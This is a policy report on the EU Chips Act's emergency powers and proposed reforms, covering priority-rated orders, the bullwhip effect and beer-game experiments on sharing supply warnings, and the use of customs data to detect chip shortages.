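When the Commission has concrete and reliable evidence that both conditions hold, it consults the ESB and may propose activation to the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote. Activation needs a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and the ministers have no deadline. They can activate the crisis stage for up to 12 months and extend it if the Commission proposes an extension. During the crisis stage, the Commission must report to the ESB and the European Parliament at least every three months. Leaving the decision to ministers slows the response, but it means that elected governments must agree before officials can override private contracts.

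All emergency measures end as soon as the crisis stage does. Chips take months to make, so a plant's obligation to prioritize an order received late in the crisis stage might end before the chips are ready.

Checking the evidence can be slow with 27 governments involved, so the Commission set up a Task Force on Situational Analysis during the 2025 dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia. This small group of experts helps the Commission assess fast-moving events and reports to the European Semiconductor Board (ESB). The evaluation gives the number of participating member states as eight in one place and six in another.

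### The three emergency powers

The Commission can ask companies anywhere in the chip supply chain what they can produce, how much capacity they have and what is holding up production. The proposal suggests more specific questions about current and normal stocks, average lead times, and expected output over the next three months. Some of these would also cover stocks at plants outside the EU that a company runs or buys from. A company that intentionally or through gross negligence gives false or incomplete answers, or misses the deadline, could be fined up to €300,000, or up to €50,000 if it is a small or medium-sized business.

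The Commission can issue **priority-rated orders**, which certain chipmakers must accept and fill before others. Under the 2023 Act, this duty applies to plants with the legal status of either an "integrated production facility", which handles several steps of chipmaking itself, or an "open EU foundry", which reserves part of its capacity for outside customers. In return, both get help with permits and preferential access to EU-funded test facilities. The proposal would merge the two statuses. It would also extend the duty to "strategic projects", a new category of supported investments, and confirm that other chip companies can accept the duty as a condition of public support.

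Another clause requires companies that receive a priority order from a foreign government to tell the Commission, which can respond with an order of its own if critical sectors are seriously affected. The United States can issue priority orders under the Defense Production Act, and a European plant that obeyed one might have to delay supplies to a European hospital or power company.

Under the proposal, the Commission may use these orders only as a last resort, and it must offer a fair price and hear the company first. It may not order anything that the plant cannot make or that would put the company's survival at serious risk. The buyer must belong to a critical sector or supply one, and must have taken sensible precautions, which gives hospitals and utilities some reason to keep their own stocks. The chipmaker is not liable to customers whose deliveries it delays, so those customers bear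 the cost.

A company that refused an order could face a penalty of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day, or roughly €400,000 a day for a company with annual sales of €10 billion. At that rate, one day of refusal would cost more than the maximum fine for a false answer to an information request.

**Common purchasing.** If at least two member states ask, the Commission can buy crisis-relevant products on behalf of every government that wants to take part, which would stop them from bidding against one another. Under the proposal, the Commission could also help pay for production in exchange for first claim on the output. But common purchasing covers only public procurement, and public bodies mostly buy finished equipment rather than chips. A private maker of medical scanners short of one component would get more help from a priority-rated order.

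### The plant in Dresden

The European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC) is an example of what governments get for their money. TSMC leads the joint venture, and its partners are the German companies Bosch and Infineon and the Dutch company NXP. ESMC's fab in Dresden will cost more than €10 billion and use 12- to 28-nanometre processes, which suit cars and industrial equipment. Production should begin in late 2027 and reach full capacity in 2029.

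The European Commission believes public support was essential to ESMC's plant. It approved German subsidies for the plant and, in October 2025, granted it special status under the Chips Act. ESMC has pledged in return to put EU and German orders first in a supply crisis. It will also serve customers other than its owners, with a focus on small companies and start-ups.

Suppose the Council activates the crisis stage in 2030 and a ventilator maker cannot get a 28-nanometre microcontroller. The Commission would check that the company had tried its stocks and other suppliers, consult the European Semiconductor Board, hear the view of the chipmaker ESMC, and then send ESMC an order specifying the quantity, deadline and price. ESMC would start those wafers before others, perhaps including wafers for Bosch's brake systems, and finish them about three months later.

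If the microcontroller was designed for another foundry's process, ESMC could probably not make it without months of redesign. The finished wafers might also have to be packaged in Asia, where the Commission cannot give orders. ESMC's extra capacity will probably do more for European supply than its crisis pledge, because that capacity will serve customers whether or not the Council activates the crisis stage.

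By late 2025, only three other projects had received the same status: Infineon's in Dresden, STMicroelectronics' in Catania and ams OSRAM's in Austria. None of the four specialises in memory or leading-edge processors, so priority-rated orders would help little in a shortage of either. The Commission had approved subsidies for 11 projects, which together represented more than €32 billion in public and private investment, and more applications for the status were in progress.

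Confusion about the rules also kept the number down. Companies believed they needed a subsidy to get the status. In May 2024 one company applied without a subsidy, hoping official recognition would impress investors, but the Commission's staff concluded that it did not qualify. The proposal would make clear that a plant can have the status without a subsidy.

### What the 2026 evaluation found

By November 2025, when the European Commission stopped collecting data for its evaluation, the Council had never activated the crisis stage. Only the power to request information was ready for use. The Commission had not yet adopted the detailed rules for priority-rated orders, the Act's most forceful power, and the plants subject to these orders would not operate until 2028, about five years after the Act took effect. Common purchasing was legally available, but officials were still working out which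 departments would handle the technical, legal and budgetary work.

Other preparations were also incomplete. Several member states had not submitted full lists of key market actors because they had trouble getting information from companies. The ESB had not yet examined the crisis tools, although this was part of its job. A contract for outside analytical support began only in September 2025, two years after the Act took effect.

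The system is cheap to run, at about €3.6 million a year, though some of that total is modelled rather than measured. The Commission estimates that monitoring and coordination cost about €1.5 million a year at EU level and another €1.5 million across all the member states. Companies spend about €0.6 million, assuming around 50 firms each put in 160 hours.

Only about 20 Commission officials work on the whole Chips Act, including its research and subsidy rules, while the office that ran the US chip subsidies began with about 120. The comparison is imperfect because the US office distributed money itself, whereas in Europe national governments do that. Still, 20 people with other duties would have little time to gather and check data from hundreds of companies in a fast-moving crisis.

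The Commission kept most of the system's output from companies, partly to protect confidential data and partly because it feared that a warning would set off panic buying and make the shortage worse. In its 2025 consultation, 40% of the 96 respondents either did not know whether the Act's provisions on monitoring and crisis response were meeting their objectives or had no involvement with them. Another 30% thought the provisions were not meeting their objectives.

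The Commission was judging its own work and published the results alongside a request for wider powers, which is a reason to treat its praise for the ESB with some caution. Its admissions of unfinished rules and missing lists are more convincing, because officials gain little by inventing such problems.

### What Chips Act 2.0 would change

The main new element is a Business-to-Business Semiconductor Supply Chain Platform, an industry-led digital model of the supply chain. Companies would supply data and get back anonymised reports, early warnings and the results of stress tests, which simulate a disruption to find out where supply would fail. They would not see one another's data, and the rules would forbid them from exchanging sensitive details such as prices, sales or production levels. The Platform would have to report any detected or expected disruption to the Commission without undue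 delay.

The Commission estimates that setting up and running the Platform will cost about €70 million, and wants it to pay for itself in the medium term. That is nearly 20 times the current system's annual cost, but small compared with the proposal's industrial aims. The Commission hopes to attract €120 billion of public and private investment in chips by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* (2026).

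Most companies could choose whether to join, but production plants that wanted the special status would have to join. Only "domestic" companies could be members, though the term also includes companies from countries that have agreed to open public procurement to European bidders. American, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese firms would therefore probably qualify, since all four economies have joined the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. Nexperia probably would not, because its owner is Chinese and China has not joined the agreement.

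The proposal would also let the Commission demand information before a crisis, after an alert and after consulting the ESB at an extraordinary meeting. The requests could go to any company in the chip supply chain that does business in the EU, including foreign ones, with the same fines as in the crisis stage. Active members of the Platform would be exempt, and the Commission would question the Platform instead.

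| Stage | 2023 Act | Proposal: Platform members | Proposal: other companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine monitoring | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| After an alert | Voluntary | Exempt from direct requests | Compulsory |
| Crisis stage | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |

The exemption gives companies a reason to join the Platform, but it could leave the Commission without useful detail. A company outside the Platform would have to answer questions about its own stocks, while the articles do not specify whether the Platform must hand over an individual member's figures. Aggregated data can show officials that a chip is running short across Europe, but not which companies still hold supplies.

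Carmakers could also face new duties. The Commission could designate industries that rely heavily on chips as "risk-prone sectors", and the proposal mentions cars, data centres and industrial automation as examples of exposed industries. The Commission would first recommend precautions to a designated sector, and could then require companies that did not take them to hold stocks or find a second supplier. It could do this without a crisis stage, so the power could reach the factories that the list of critical sectors leaves out. Compulsory stocks could also help more than a priority order in a sudden disruption, because the chips would already exist.

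The proposal would limit what the EU tells its allies. The Commission could give foreign governments information from companies only in aggregated form, under a confidentiality agreement and after notifying the ESB. American officials could learn that European stocks of a chip were low, but not which companies were running out. During a crisis stage, a European company that a foreign government asked for chip data would also have to give that data to the Commission.

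The Commission plans to publish an EU blueprint for chip crises by the second quarter of 2027. It is meant to set out who does what before and during a crisis, drawing on a simulation that the Commission held with member states in November 2025. The blueprint needs no new law, and it could settle companies' and governments' practical questions about how the emergency powers would work.

### Compulsory disclosure and its critics

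Chips Act 2.0 will become law only if Parliament and the Council agree on a text. The European Parliament's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a summary of the proposal, says that the two decide on an equal footing, but takes no position on the disclosure rules. In September 2025, ministers from all 27 member states signed a declaration calling for a stronger Chips Act. That was eight months before the Commission published its proposed articles on compulsory requests, so the declaration is weak evidence of how the ministers will vote on them.

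Companies also gave their views in 2025, before the proposal appeared. Several industry associations, including ESIA, ZVEI and DigitalEurope, backed a central EU budget for semiconductors, and ESIA wanted closer contact between industry and the ESB. Circuit board makers and electronics assemblers asked the Commission to include them in monitoring, arguing that wider coverage would reveal more risks, but other companies were wary of handing over supply data.

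The best argument for compulsory disclosure is that the 2023 rules are circular. The Commission needs reliable evidence of a severe shortage before it can propose the crisis stage, but it can force companies to provide that evidence only once the crisis stage has begun. The voluntary system has not solved this problem. Companies have made little use of the alert system, and both the Commission and national governments struggled to get timely data during the Nexperia dispute. The 2025 simulation also pointed to the need for a mandate to collect data before a crisis.

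Companies object mainly that supply data is commercially sensitive and that sharing it could breach competition rules. They also fear that the crisis tools will create a lot of paperwork. Some complained of uncoordinated, duplicate requests from Commission departments and national governments. National authorities said that companies did not take part because nobody had explained what the data was for. The Commission responds that officials must keep the data confidential and may request only what is necessary, and that the Platform will replace many separate requests.

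The Commission may be underestimating the burden on companies of answering its information requests. It expects each request to take a large company up to ten working days of staff time and cost about €2,783, or €1.34 million in total if it questioned every company in its estimate. That works out at about €35 an hour, whereas figures in the Commission's evaluation of the existing system imply €75. The Commission's internal scrutiny board rejected the first version of the proposal's impact assessment in January 2026 and asked for clearer information about costs, among other things. The board accepted a revised version in March, with reservations on other points.

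Even at the higher rate, a request would cost a large company around €6,000, which is little compared with a day's lost production at a car plant. The concern about secrecy is more serious, because a leak about a company's stocks or customers could do lasting damage. Limiting requests to the period after an alert reduces that risk but does not remove it. Companies also can't provide information they don't have, so a carmaker that doesn't know which fab made its chips could not report it even if threatened with a €300,000 fine.

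## Theory and experiments on sharing warnings

Chips Act 2.0 would give officials more information about chip supply so that Europe can prepare for shortages. But if carmakers hear that a chip may run short and order twice what they need, the warning itself can cause a shortage. Researchers have studied this kind of reaction since the 1950s as part of the bullwhip effect, the tendency of orders to vary more than final demand as they pass up a supply chain.

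### Why orders swing more than demand

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gives the standard explanation. Its examples include Hewlett-Packard, where resellers' orders for printers varied more than customers' purchases did, and orders to the company's chip division varied even more.

"Information Distortion in a Supply Chain: The Bullwhip Effect" starts with an imaginary buyer who does not use past sales to forecast, can get any quantity after a fixed wait, pays no fixed cost per order and always faces the same price. This buyer simply replaces what it sold in the last period, so its orders vary exactly as much as its sales. Dropping each condition in turn gives one cause of the bullwhip effect. Buyers who forecast from recent sales order extra after a good month because they expect more to come. If buyers expect the supplier to run short, they order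 extra to secure a larger share. When each order has a fixed cost, buyers order in batches, often all at the same time of the month. When prices change, buyers stock up while goods are cheap.

Each of these buyers is acting sensibly, so better training would not remove the problem. Lee and colleagues concluded that companies should instead change the rules and the flow of information.

The effect of forecasting depends on the lead time. Suppose each month's demand equals a constant, plus a fraction ρ of the previous month's demand, plus a random surprise with variance σ² (variance measures how widely a quantity swings around its average). Each month the buyer orders enough to cover the demand it expects until the goods arrive. If ρ is between 0 and 1 and the lead time is L months, then:

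Variance of orders = variance of demand + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(L+1))(1 − ρ^(L+2))σ² / ((1 + ρ)(1 − ρ)²)

The added term is always positive and grows with L. A surprise this month changes the forecast for every month until delivery, and the buyer puts all those changes into a single order. The table shows the result for ρ = 0.8, chosen only for illustration.

| Lead time | Extra chips ordered when monthly demand rises by 10 | Variance of orders compared with demand |
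| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 | 1.6 times |
| 3 months | 34 | 4.2 times |
| 6 months | 42 | 6.3 times |
| 12 months | 48 | 8.2 times |

A carmaker's order passes through several companies before it reaches the chipmaker, and each company that forecasts from the orders it receives adds its own distortion.

The formula is less reliable for chips than for groceries. It assumes that buyers can return unwanted goods free of charge. Lee and colleagues thought this assumption might not matter if lead times were short and demand was not very persistent, but chips have long lead times. The model also keeps the lead time fixed, whereas in a real shortage it gets longer as orders pile up, which prompts buyers to order even more.

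### An example of inflated orders

Ordering extra to secure a share, which Lee and colleagues call the rationing game, can distort orders even when every buyer knows exactly what it needs. If three buyers each need 40 chips, but the maker has only 90 and divides them in proportion to orders, a buyer can increase its share by ordering more than 40.

| Orders | Chips each buyer gets | Demand the maker sees |
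| --- | --- | --- |
| 40, 40, 40 | 30, 30, 30 | 120 |
| 80, 40, 40 | 45, 22.5, 22.5 | 160 |
| 80, 80, 40 | 36, 36, 18 | 200 |
| 80, 80, 80 | 30, 30, 30 | 240 |

One buyer can gain by doubling its order, and if all the others do the same, a buyer that still orders only what it needs gets the fewest chips. Once every buyer has doubled its order, each is back to 30 chips, but the maker now receives orders for 240. The shortfall appears to be 150 chips when it is really 30, so a maker that built enough capacity to fill the orders would have twice as much as its customers needed.

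Orders may more than double. To get all 40 chips, a buyer has to order 1.6 times as much as each of the others, which is 64 if they each order 40 and 128 if they each order 80. In Lee and colleagues' model, buyers hold back because the maker's output is uncertain. If it turns out to be plentiful, they get everything they ordered and have to pay for it. If buyers can cancel for free, they no longer have this reason to hold back.

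Lee and colleagues describe several remedies. A maker can divide scarce goods according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers. In the example, if the three buyers had bought equal amounts before, each would get 30 chips however many it ordered. But a fast-growing company would get too little. Contracts can also limit how far buyers may change their orders. In one common form, the buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and is then bound by it. The maker can also tell buyers how much it is producing and holding. This helps when buyers fear a shortage that is not coming, but it does not stop them from competing for chips in a real one.

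Inflated orders also complicate official monitoring. The EU's proposed warning signs include unusual increases in lead times, which can result from inflated orders as well as lost production. To tell the two apart, officials need to know how many chips buyers are using and holding in stock.

### The beer game

Lee and colleagues assumed that buyers calculate correctly. The main evidence on how people actually order comes from the beer game, a simulated supply chain developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On each team, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place their own, and most wait at least four weeks for delivery. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1 a week. The players try to keep their team's total costs low, but they may not talk to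 one another.

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), the working paper behind a widely cited 1989 article, analysed 11 games with 44 players, including MIT students and business executives. Customers bought four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week on, and nothing else disturbed the system. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. Teams' costs were ten times what a simple ordering rule could have achieved with the same information. Sterman discarded another 37 games, mainly because of bookkeeping errors. These errors were slightly more common in the games with the largest swings, so the published results probably understate the swings a little.

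The players' biggest mistake was to neglect goods already on the way; on average they accounted for only about a third of them. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. Afterwards most players blamed the customers, and when asked to sketch customer demand, they typically drew it rising steeply and then collapsing.

Lee and colleagues offered another explanation, that ordering more after a rise in demand could have been reasonable because the players did not know how demand would develop. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested this with 44 business students in 11 teams. They told the students that weekly demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, so a busy week gave no information about future demand. Each student earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $20 that depended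 on the team's costs. The variance of orders still increased in 82% of the steps from one player to the next supplier, so uncertainty about demand cannot be the whole explanation. An informal test with 16 logistics professionals gave a similar figure of 75%, although the swings were smaller and many of them already knew the game.

### Sharing stock and sales data

Croson and Donohue then had another 44 students play the same game with a chart of everyone's current stocks and backlogs on their screens. The players furthest from the customer benefited most.

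| Player | Variance of orders without shared stock data | With shared stock data | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 5.6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 8.5% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 51.5% |
| Manufacturer | 58.0 | 36.4 | 37.2% |

Even with the chart, 42 of the 44 players still made the main mistake of giving too little weight to goods on the way. Croson and Donohue think the chart helped because distributors and manufacturers could see their customers' stocks falling and prepare for the next order.

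If the same is true of chips, a warning system should collect stock figures from carmakers and distributors as well as from fabs. Participants in the European Commission's workshops similarly said that EU monitoring focused mainly on manufacturers and should extend to distributors and major users. But the companies with the most useful data may gain the least from sharing it. Lee and colleagues recognised this problem but did not say why a retailer should share its figures, beyond suggesting that companies could divide the savings.

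Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, repeated the laboratory comparison at two American universities as part of a project covering ten prominent experiments, described in *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* (2023). Sharing stock data lowered the median variance by 36% among 224 students in Wisconsin and by 14% among 260 in Texas, compared with 24% in the original study. Only the Wisconsin result was statistically significant (p = 0.048). In Texas, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 22% of the time if sharing had no effect. The original result was also borderline (p = 0.056, as calculated by Katok and colleagues). Sharing stock data probably helps somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

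A few players in the new experiments placed enormous orders, which hadn't happened in the original. In Wisconsin, these orders made the average variance higher with shared data than without it, though the difference was not significant. Medians barely reflect such players, but in a real market a few very large buyers could take most of the available supply.

Sharing sales data has a similarly mixed record. In a 2003 experiment, Croson and Donohue found that showing retail sales to all players reduced swings in upstream orders when demand was stable. In *Supply Chain Decision Making*, Steckel, Gupta and Banerji (2004) found that shorter ordering and delivery cycles helped, but the value of shared sales data depended on the pattern of demand. The benefit of sharing sales data may not carry over to AI chips, because demand for them has not been stable.

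None of these experiments modelled a chip supply chain. The factory in the beer game can make any quantity in three weeks, whereas a chip fab can be full for years. The game therefore leaves out the capacity limit that makes chip shortages so hard to end.

### Hoarding and public warnings

Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, studied a version of the beer game in which players had no good reason to hoard. Customer demand was constant, and every player knew it. Each supplier had only one customer, so nobody had to compete for goods. Yet 22% of the participants placed orders more than 25 times customer demand, according to Sterman's account for MIT Sloan. When deliveries slowed, some players built up bigger stocks and ordered more than they needed, which slowed deliveries further.

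This supports the Commission's fear of panic buying. But the players were reacting to late deliveries, not to an official warning, and nobody had told them how much stock their suppliers held. The stock-sharing experiments suggest that such figures can calm some players. A vague warning that chips may run short gives buyers a reason to order early and no way to judge how much they need. Most buyers have a reason to wait if they are told that a plant has lost 5% of its output of two products and that existing stocks will last ten weeks.

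The effect of a warning also depends on whether fabs have spare capacity when it comes. If they do, extra orders lead to extra chips, and the stocks that buyers build up will soften the shortage. If every fab is full, a rumour alone can leave some buyers short. Suppose the maker in the earlier example has 130 chips, more than enough for three buyers who need 40 each, and serves whoever orders first. One buyer hears a rumour and takes 80. The other two must share the remaining 50, which leaves them 30 short between them.

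Sterman thought it implausible that real managers would forget their own orders as the students did. He suggested that the problem in industry is instead that each company knows its own orders but not its competitors'. A government that collected order data from all the companies could publish the total, which might show a chipmaker that its customers had together ordered far more than they could use.

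### Confidential, delayed and public warnings

A confidential warning goes only to other governments or selected companies. It avoids a general rush for chips and lets officials check the facts, perhaps by finding out which hospitals are at risk. But a company that receives the warning can buy before its competitors do. This hurts small buyers without good contacts the most, and if the news leaks, they may assume that the authorities are hiding something worse.

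Secrecy also prevents less stockpiling than it seems to, because many companies have other sources of information. The Commission found that industry relied on commercial networks for early warnings, but only 34% of the 93 organisations that answered the relevant question in its 2025 consultation had their own system for monitoring chip supply. If officials say nothing, well-informed companies can still stock up before the others learn of a shortage.

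Officials can instead delay publication for a few days while they count stocks and ask chipmakers how they will divide what remains. A few days' delay does little harm after a fire, but a delay of months during a surge in demand leaves companies less time to add capacity.

A public warning reaches everyone at once and lets outsiders check later whether the government was right. Its main danger is hoarding, which depends partly on how sellers divide scarce chips. If a chipmaker has already promised to allocate chips based on past purchases, news of a shortage gives its customers no reason to inflate their orders. They could still buy up stock from distributors, so the promise works best when distributors make it too.

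After a sudden loss of supply, it is probably best to send a confidential alert on the first day and, within a week or so, publish a notice that gives quantities and explains how sellers will divide the remaining chips. For a slow rise in demand, regularly publishing stocks and lead times seems safer than issuing a single dramatic warning, because buyers would get used to the figures and be less likely to panic over one bad month. No experiment described here tested either approach.

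### When a government gains by hiding a shortage

The beer game cannot show how governments would treat one another. Its players earned more by lowering their team's total costs, whereas governments answer to their own voters and industries. In Croson and Donohue's version, the computer displayed everyone's true stocks, so nobody could misreport or withhold them. The players were also students with a few dollars at stake and no history with other teams, while governments remember past disputes and expect to deal with each other again.

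Suppose the three buyers are now the industries of three allied countries, each needing 40 chips, and one government learns early that only 90 will be available. If it tells its partners and all three industries order honestly, each gets 30. If it tells only its own companies and they order 64, they get all 40 they need, while the other two countries get 25 each. In a single shortage, then, a country can get more chips by keeping the warning secret.

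Future shortages do not automatically change this. If each country is the first to know equally often and always keeps quiet, it will get 40 chips in one crisis out of three and 25 in the other two, for an average of 30, the same as if everyone were open. Sharing warnings is therefore worthwhile only if it brings an extra benefit. It does if a partner with early notice can release stocks or make more chips. It also does if deep shortages cause disproportionate harm, because secrecy leaves each country 15 chips short in two crises out of three, while openness leaves it 10 short every time.

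However, some countries would learn of problems first more often than others. Taiwan and South Korea would usually hear of trouble in an advanced fab before Europe did, so they would give many more warnings about fabs than they received. They might also fear that a warning would lead customers to move orders elsewhere. Partners could encourage them to share by offering early news of problems with machines and chemicals, or reliable figures on how many chips the partners' car and electronics companies hold. But the partners also have reasons to hold back, since a country that admits its stocks are low may face higher prices or pressure from a rival. It might also exaggerate its needs to get a larger share, as the buyers in the rationing game do.

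The risk of getting caught also matters. Other governments will soon learn of a fire in a fab, so hiding it gains a few days at most and damages trust. A surge in demand, which has no clear start, is easier to conceal.

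## What trade data, company reports and a crisis exercise reveal

A government that cannot count on its partners for a warning can look for signs of a shortage itself. In the EU, much of the research on how to do this comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. Its economists have examined what officials could learn from the Supply Chain Alert Notification (SCAN) system, which the Commission uses to monitor customs data. Customs data have an advantage over surveys because importers must declare their goods whether or not they want to help the authorities.

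### How SCAN works

Economists in the Commission's industry department designed SCAN for traded goods in general and first tried it on products such as solar panels. Bonnet and Ciani (2023) used it in *Applying the SCAN methodology to the Semiconductor Supply Chain* to study 74 products, from purified silicon to chipmaking machines and finished chips. They looked for products that the EU would struggle to replace, then checked whether those imports had become scarcer and more expensive.

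To find products that are hard to replace, they calculated four measures from annual data. The table's last column gives the 2021 results for one product, dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips that store up to 512 megabits. DRAM is a computer's main working memory.

| Measure | Formula | Threshold | Small DRAM chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concentration index | Sum of the squared shares of each country that supplies the EU from outside | 0.4 | 0.39 |
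| Largest supplier | Highest share of any one of those countries | 50% | 59.1% (Taiwan) |
| Import-export ratio | Imports from outside the EU ÷ all exports by EU countries, including to one another | 1 | 0.6 |
| Exposure | Imports from outside the EU ÷ (those imports + EU production) | 60% | 98.7% |

The concentration index is close to 0 when many countries each supply a little and equals 1 when a single country supplies everything. Taiwan's 59.1% share contributes 0.591², or 0.35, to the DRAM figure, and all the other suppliers together add 0.04.

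A product is at medium risk if it exceeds at least one of the two concentration thresholds and at least one of the two replacement thresholds (import-export ratio and exposure). It is at high risk if it exceeds all four. Small DRAM chips are at medium risk because they exceed the thresholds for largest supplier and exposure.

The two replacement measures give conflicting results for DRAM. The import-export ratio shows that EU countries exported more of these chips than they imported, but the exposure figure implies that they made almost none. European traders probably import the chips and resell many of them, which inflates exports. Bonnet and Ciani use both measures because each has flaws. Exports are only a rough guide to production, and the official production figures have gaps, partly for confidentiality reasons.

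Bonnet and Ciani next used monthly data to compare the average price (value divided by quantity) and quantity of imports over the latest three months with the average for the same months in three earlier years. A loss of supply should raise the price and reduce the quantity, whereas extra demand should raise both. A product is in "high distress" if it is at medium or high risk and its price has risen while its quantity has fallen.

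Between November 2022 and January 2023, small DRAM chips cost 51.5% more than in the comparison period and the EU imported 46.2% fewer of them, which put them in high distress. Ten of the 74 products were at medium or high risk, and six of those ten were in high distress, including diodes and the fans that cool processors.

There is some reason to doubt those six alarms. The test sets no minimum size for a change, so diodes qualified even though imports had fallen by only 0.8%. The six also made up 13% of all the products with rising prices and falling quantities, which implies that about 46 of the 74 products showed that pattern at once. A shared cause, such as general inflation or a weaker euro, is more likely than 46 separate shortages.

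The DRAM alarm is also doubtful because it concerned an old product. A 512-megabit chip holds 64 megabytes, which was tiny by 2022, and manufacturers tend to stop making such chips. Imports then fall and prices rise even if most buyers have moved on. The wider memory industry was in a slump that winter, and the larger DRAM chips that most computers use were not among the ten products at risk. A factory that still needed the old chips may well have been short of them, but an official who read the alarm as a sign of a general memory shortage would have been wrong.

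### Gaps in the customs data

Customs officers classify goods with eight-digit codes, many of which are too broad to show a shortage of one type of chip. One code covers most "processors and controllers", so a car's microcontroller can share it with a phone processor. Suppose microcontrollers make up 10% of the chips imported under a code and their imports fall by half. The total drops by only 5%, and a 6% rise in imports of the other chips would cancel that drop, so the figures could look normal while car factories were closing.

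Another trade code covers both light-sensitive components and solar cells. China supplied 88.6% of EU imports under it in 2021, and the product exceeded all four risk thresholds. Imports then rose by 148.4%, probably because Europeans were buying solar panels, so the increase is weak evidence about the supply of light sensors for industry.

The 74 codes don't capture some important parts of the chip supply. A microcontroller that arrives inside a finished brake unit is recorded as a car part, and chip design and other services are mostly missing from trade data. Production problems inside the EU can also make the data misleading, because SCAN tracks imports from outside the EU. If a fab in Dresden burned down, its customers would try to import replacements, and the rise in imports would look like healthy demand.

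Officials also cannot judge an import's importance by its value. Raw materials made up only 0.7% of the value of the EU's listed imports in 2021, but half of the raw materials were at medium risk, and a fab cannot run without its inputs.

Public EU trade data also appear two to three months late. The Commission can see newer figures in its Surveillance system, which it says collects customs declarations from national authorities and updates volumes daily. But averaging over three months delays the warning even when the data are current. If imports halve at the start of the third month, the three-month average falls by only a sixth.

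### A test on the 2021 memory shortage

Bonnet and Ciani also looked back at a known disruption. In December 2020 a power cut hit a DRAM fab in Taiwan owned by the American company Micron, and a drought the following year further strained Taiwanese chipmakers. From the start of 2021, prices rose and quantities fell for two kinds of DRAM that the EU imported from Taiwan, as the method predicts. The largest movements came only in the second half of the year, six months or more after the power cut. For a third category, memory modules, prices rose but quantities held steady.

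The delay may arise because existing contracts keep prices fixed for a while and suppliers can ship from stock. Buyers who hear of an accident may also rush to buy up their suppliers' stock, so that imports rise before they fall. The data would then suggest strong demand at first, when officials need to know that supply has failed.

The researchers tested one case, which they chose because they already knew a shortage had happened. Such a test can show that the pattern appears during a shortage, but not how often it appears when there is none. Bonnet and Ciani call their evidence descriptive and recommend testing the thresholds on more past disruptions.

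The measures of risk have somewhat broader support. Bonnet and Ciani cite a 2022 Commission study by Benoit and colleagues, which covered the full range of traded products and found that those with highly concentrated imports were the ones that suffered marked price pressure and shortages early in the pandemic. Import concentration therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to which products are vulnerable, but not to when the next shortage will happen.

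### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good indicator produces many false alarms when the event it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose that shortages begin in 5% of product-quarters (one product watched for one quarter), and that an indicator detects 80% of them but also goes off in 10% of the product-quarters when no shortage begins. Out of 1,000 product-quarters, shortages begin in 50, and the indicator detects 40 of them. It also goes off in 95 of the other 950, so 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, are correct.

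These figures and the variations below are illustrative. Bonnet and Ciani did not estimate how many shortages SCAN catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

| Product-quarters with a shortage | Shortages caught | False alarm rate | True alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
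| 5% | 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 5% | 64% | 1% | 32 | about 10 | 77% |

On the first row's assumptions, officials watching SCAN's 74 products would get about 40 alarms a year, and 28 of them would be false.

In the last row, officials act only when two such indicators go off together. Most alarms are then right, but officials miss more than a third of the shortages. The calculation assumes that the two indicators' errors are independent, which is optimistic because panic buying, for example, can raise prices and lengthen lead times at the same time.

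An alarm that is right 30% of the time is still worth having. The chance of a shortage rises from 5% to 30% when the alarm sounds and falls to about 1% when it doesn't. A 30% chance is enough reason for an official to call a few distributors, but a poor reason to issue a public warning, because buyers may hoard in response.

### News, lead times, stocks and prices

Because no indicator is reliable alone, the JRC's researchers proposed a toolbox that combines several. Molnar, Nardo and Zaurino (2024) divide it into structural indicators, which describe the market and supplier network, and real-time tools. According to Casadomo (2024), a Spanish trade news site, the real-time tools track online news, natural disasters and other crises. Molnar and colleagues accept that each tool gives only a partial picture and that officials still need experts and companies to interpret the results. The toolbox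 was not yet in regular use when the European Commission evaluated the Chips Act. The Commission's contractor is supposed to gather the data and update the indicators.

**News and disaster reports** are the quickest source. Officials can learn of an earthquake near a fab within minutes, but they then have to work out whether it matters, mostly from information that isn't in the news. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #1* (2022), a policy brief from a Berlin think tank, gives the example of an earthquake that disrupts production of a microcontroller. The effect on buyers depends on whether they can use another company's part, how much stock they and their distributors hold, and whether another foundry can make the chip.

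Lead times concern chips that have yet to arrive, so they can lengthen before customs data show a fall in deliveries. But it is hard to tell why they have lengthened, since inflated orders or a damaged plant can be the cause. All About Industries, a trade publication, describes another cause in the market for NAND flash, the memory that stores data when the power is off. Makers had restricted capacity during a downturn and could not expand quickly when demand from data centres picked up in 2024 and 2025. Buyers were waiting longer, but officials looking for an accident or panic buying would have found neither.

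**Chip stocks** show officials how long factories can keep running. The US Department of Commerce found that chip buyers had only a few days' stock left in 2021, which explained why small delays were stopping production. But companies seldom publish their stocks of individual chips. Their accounts usually give only the total value of their inventory, which can rise even while a microcontroller they need is running out.

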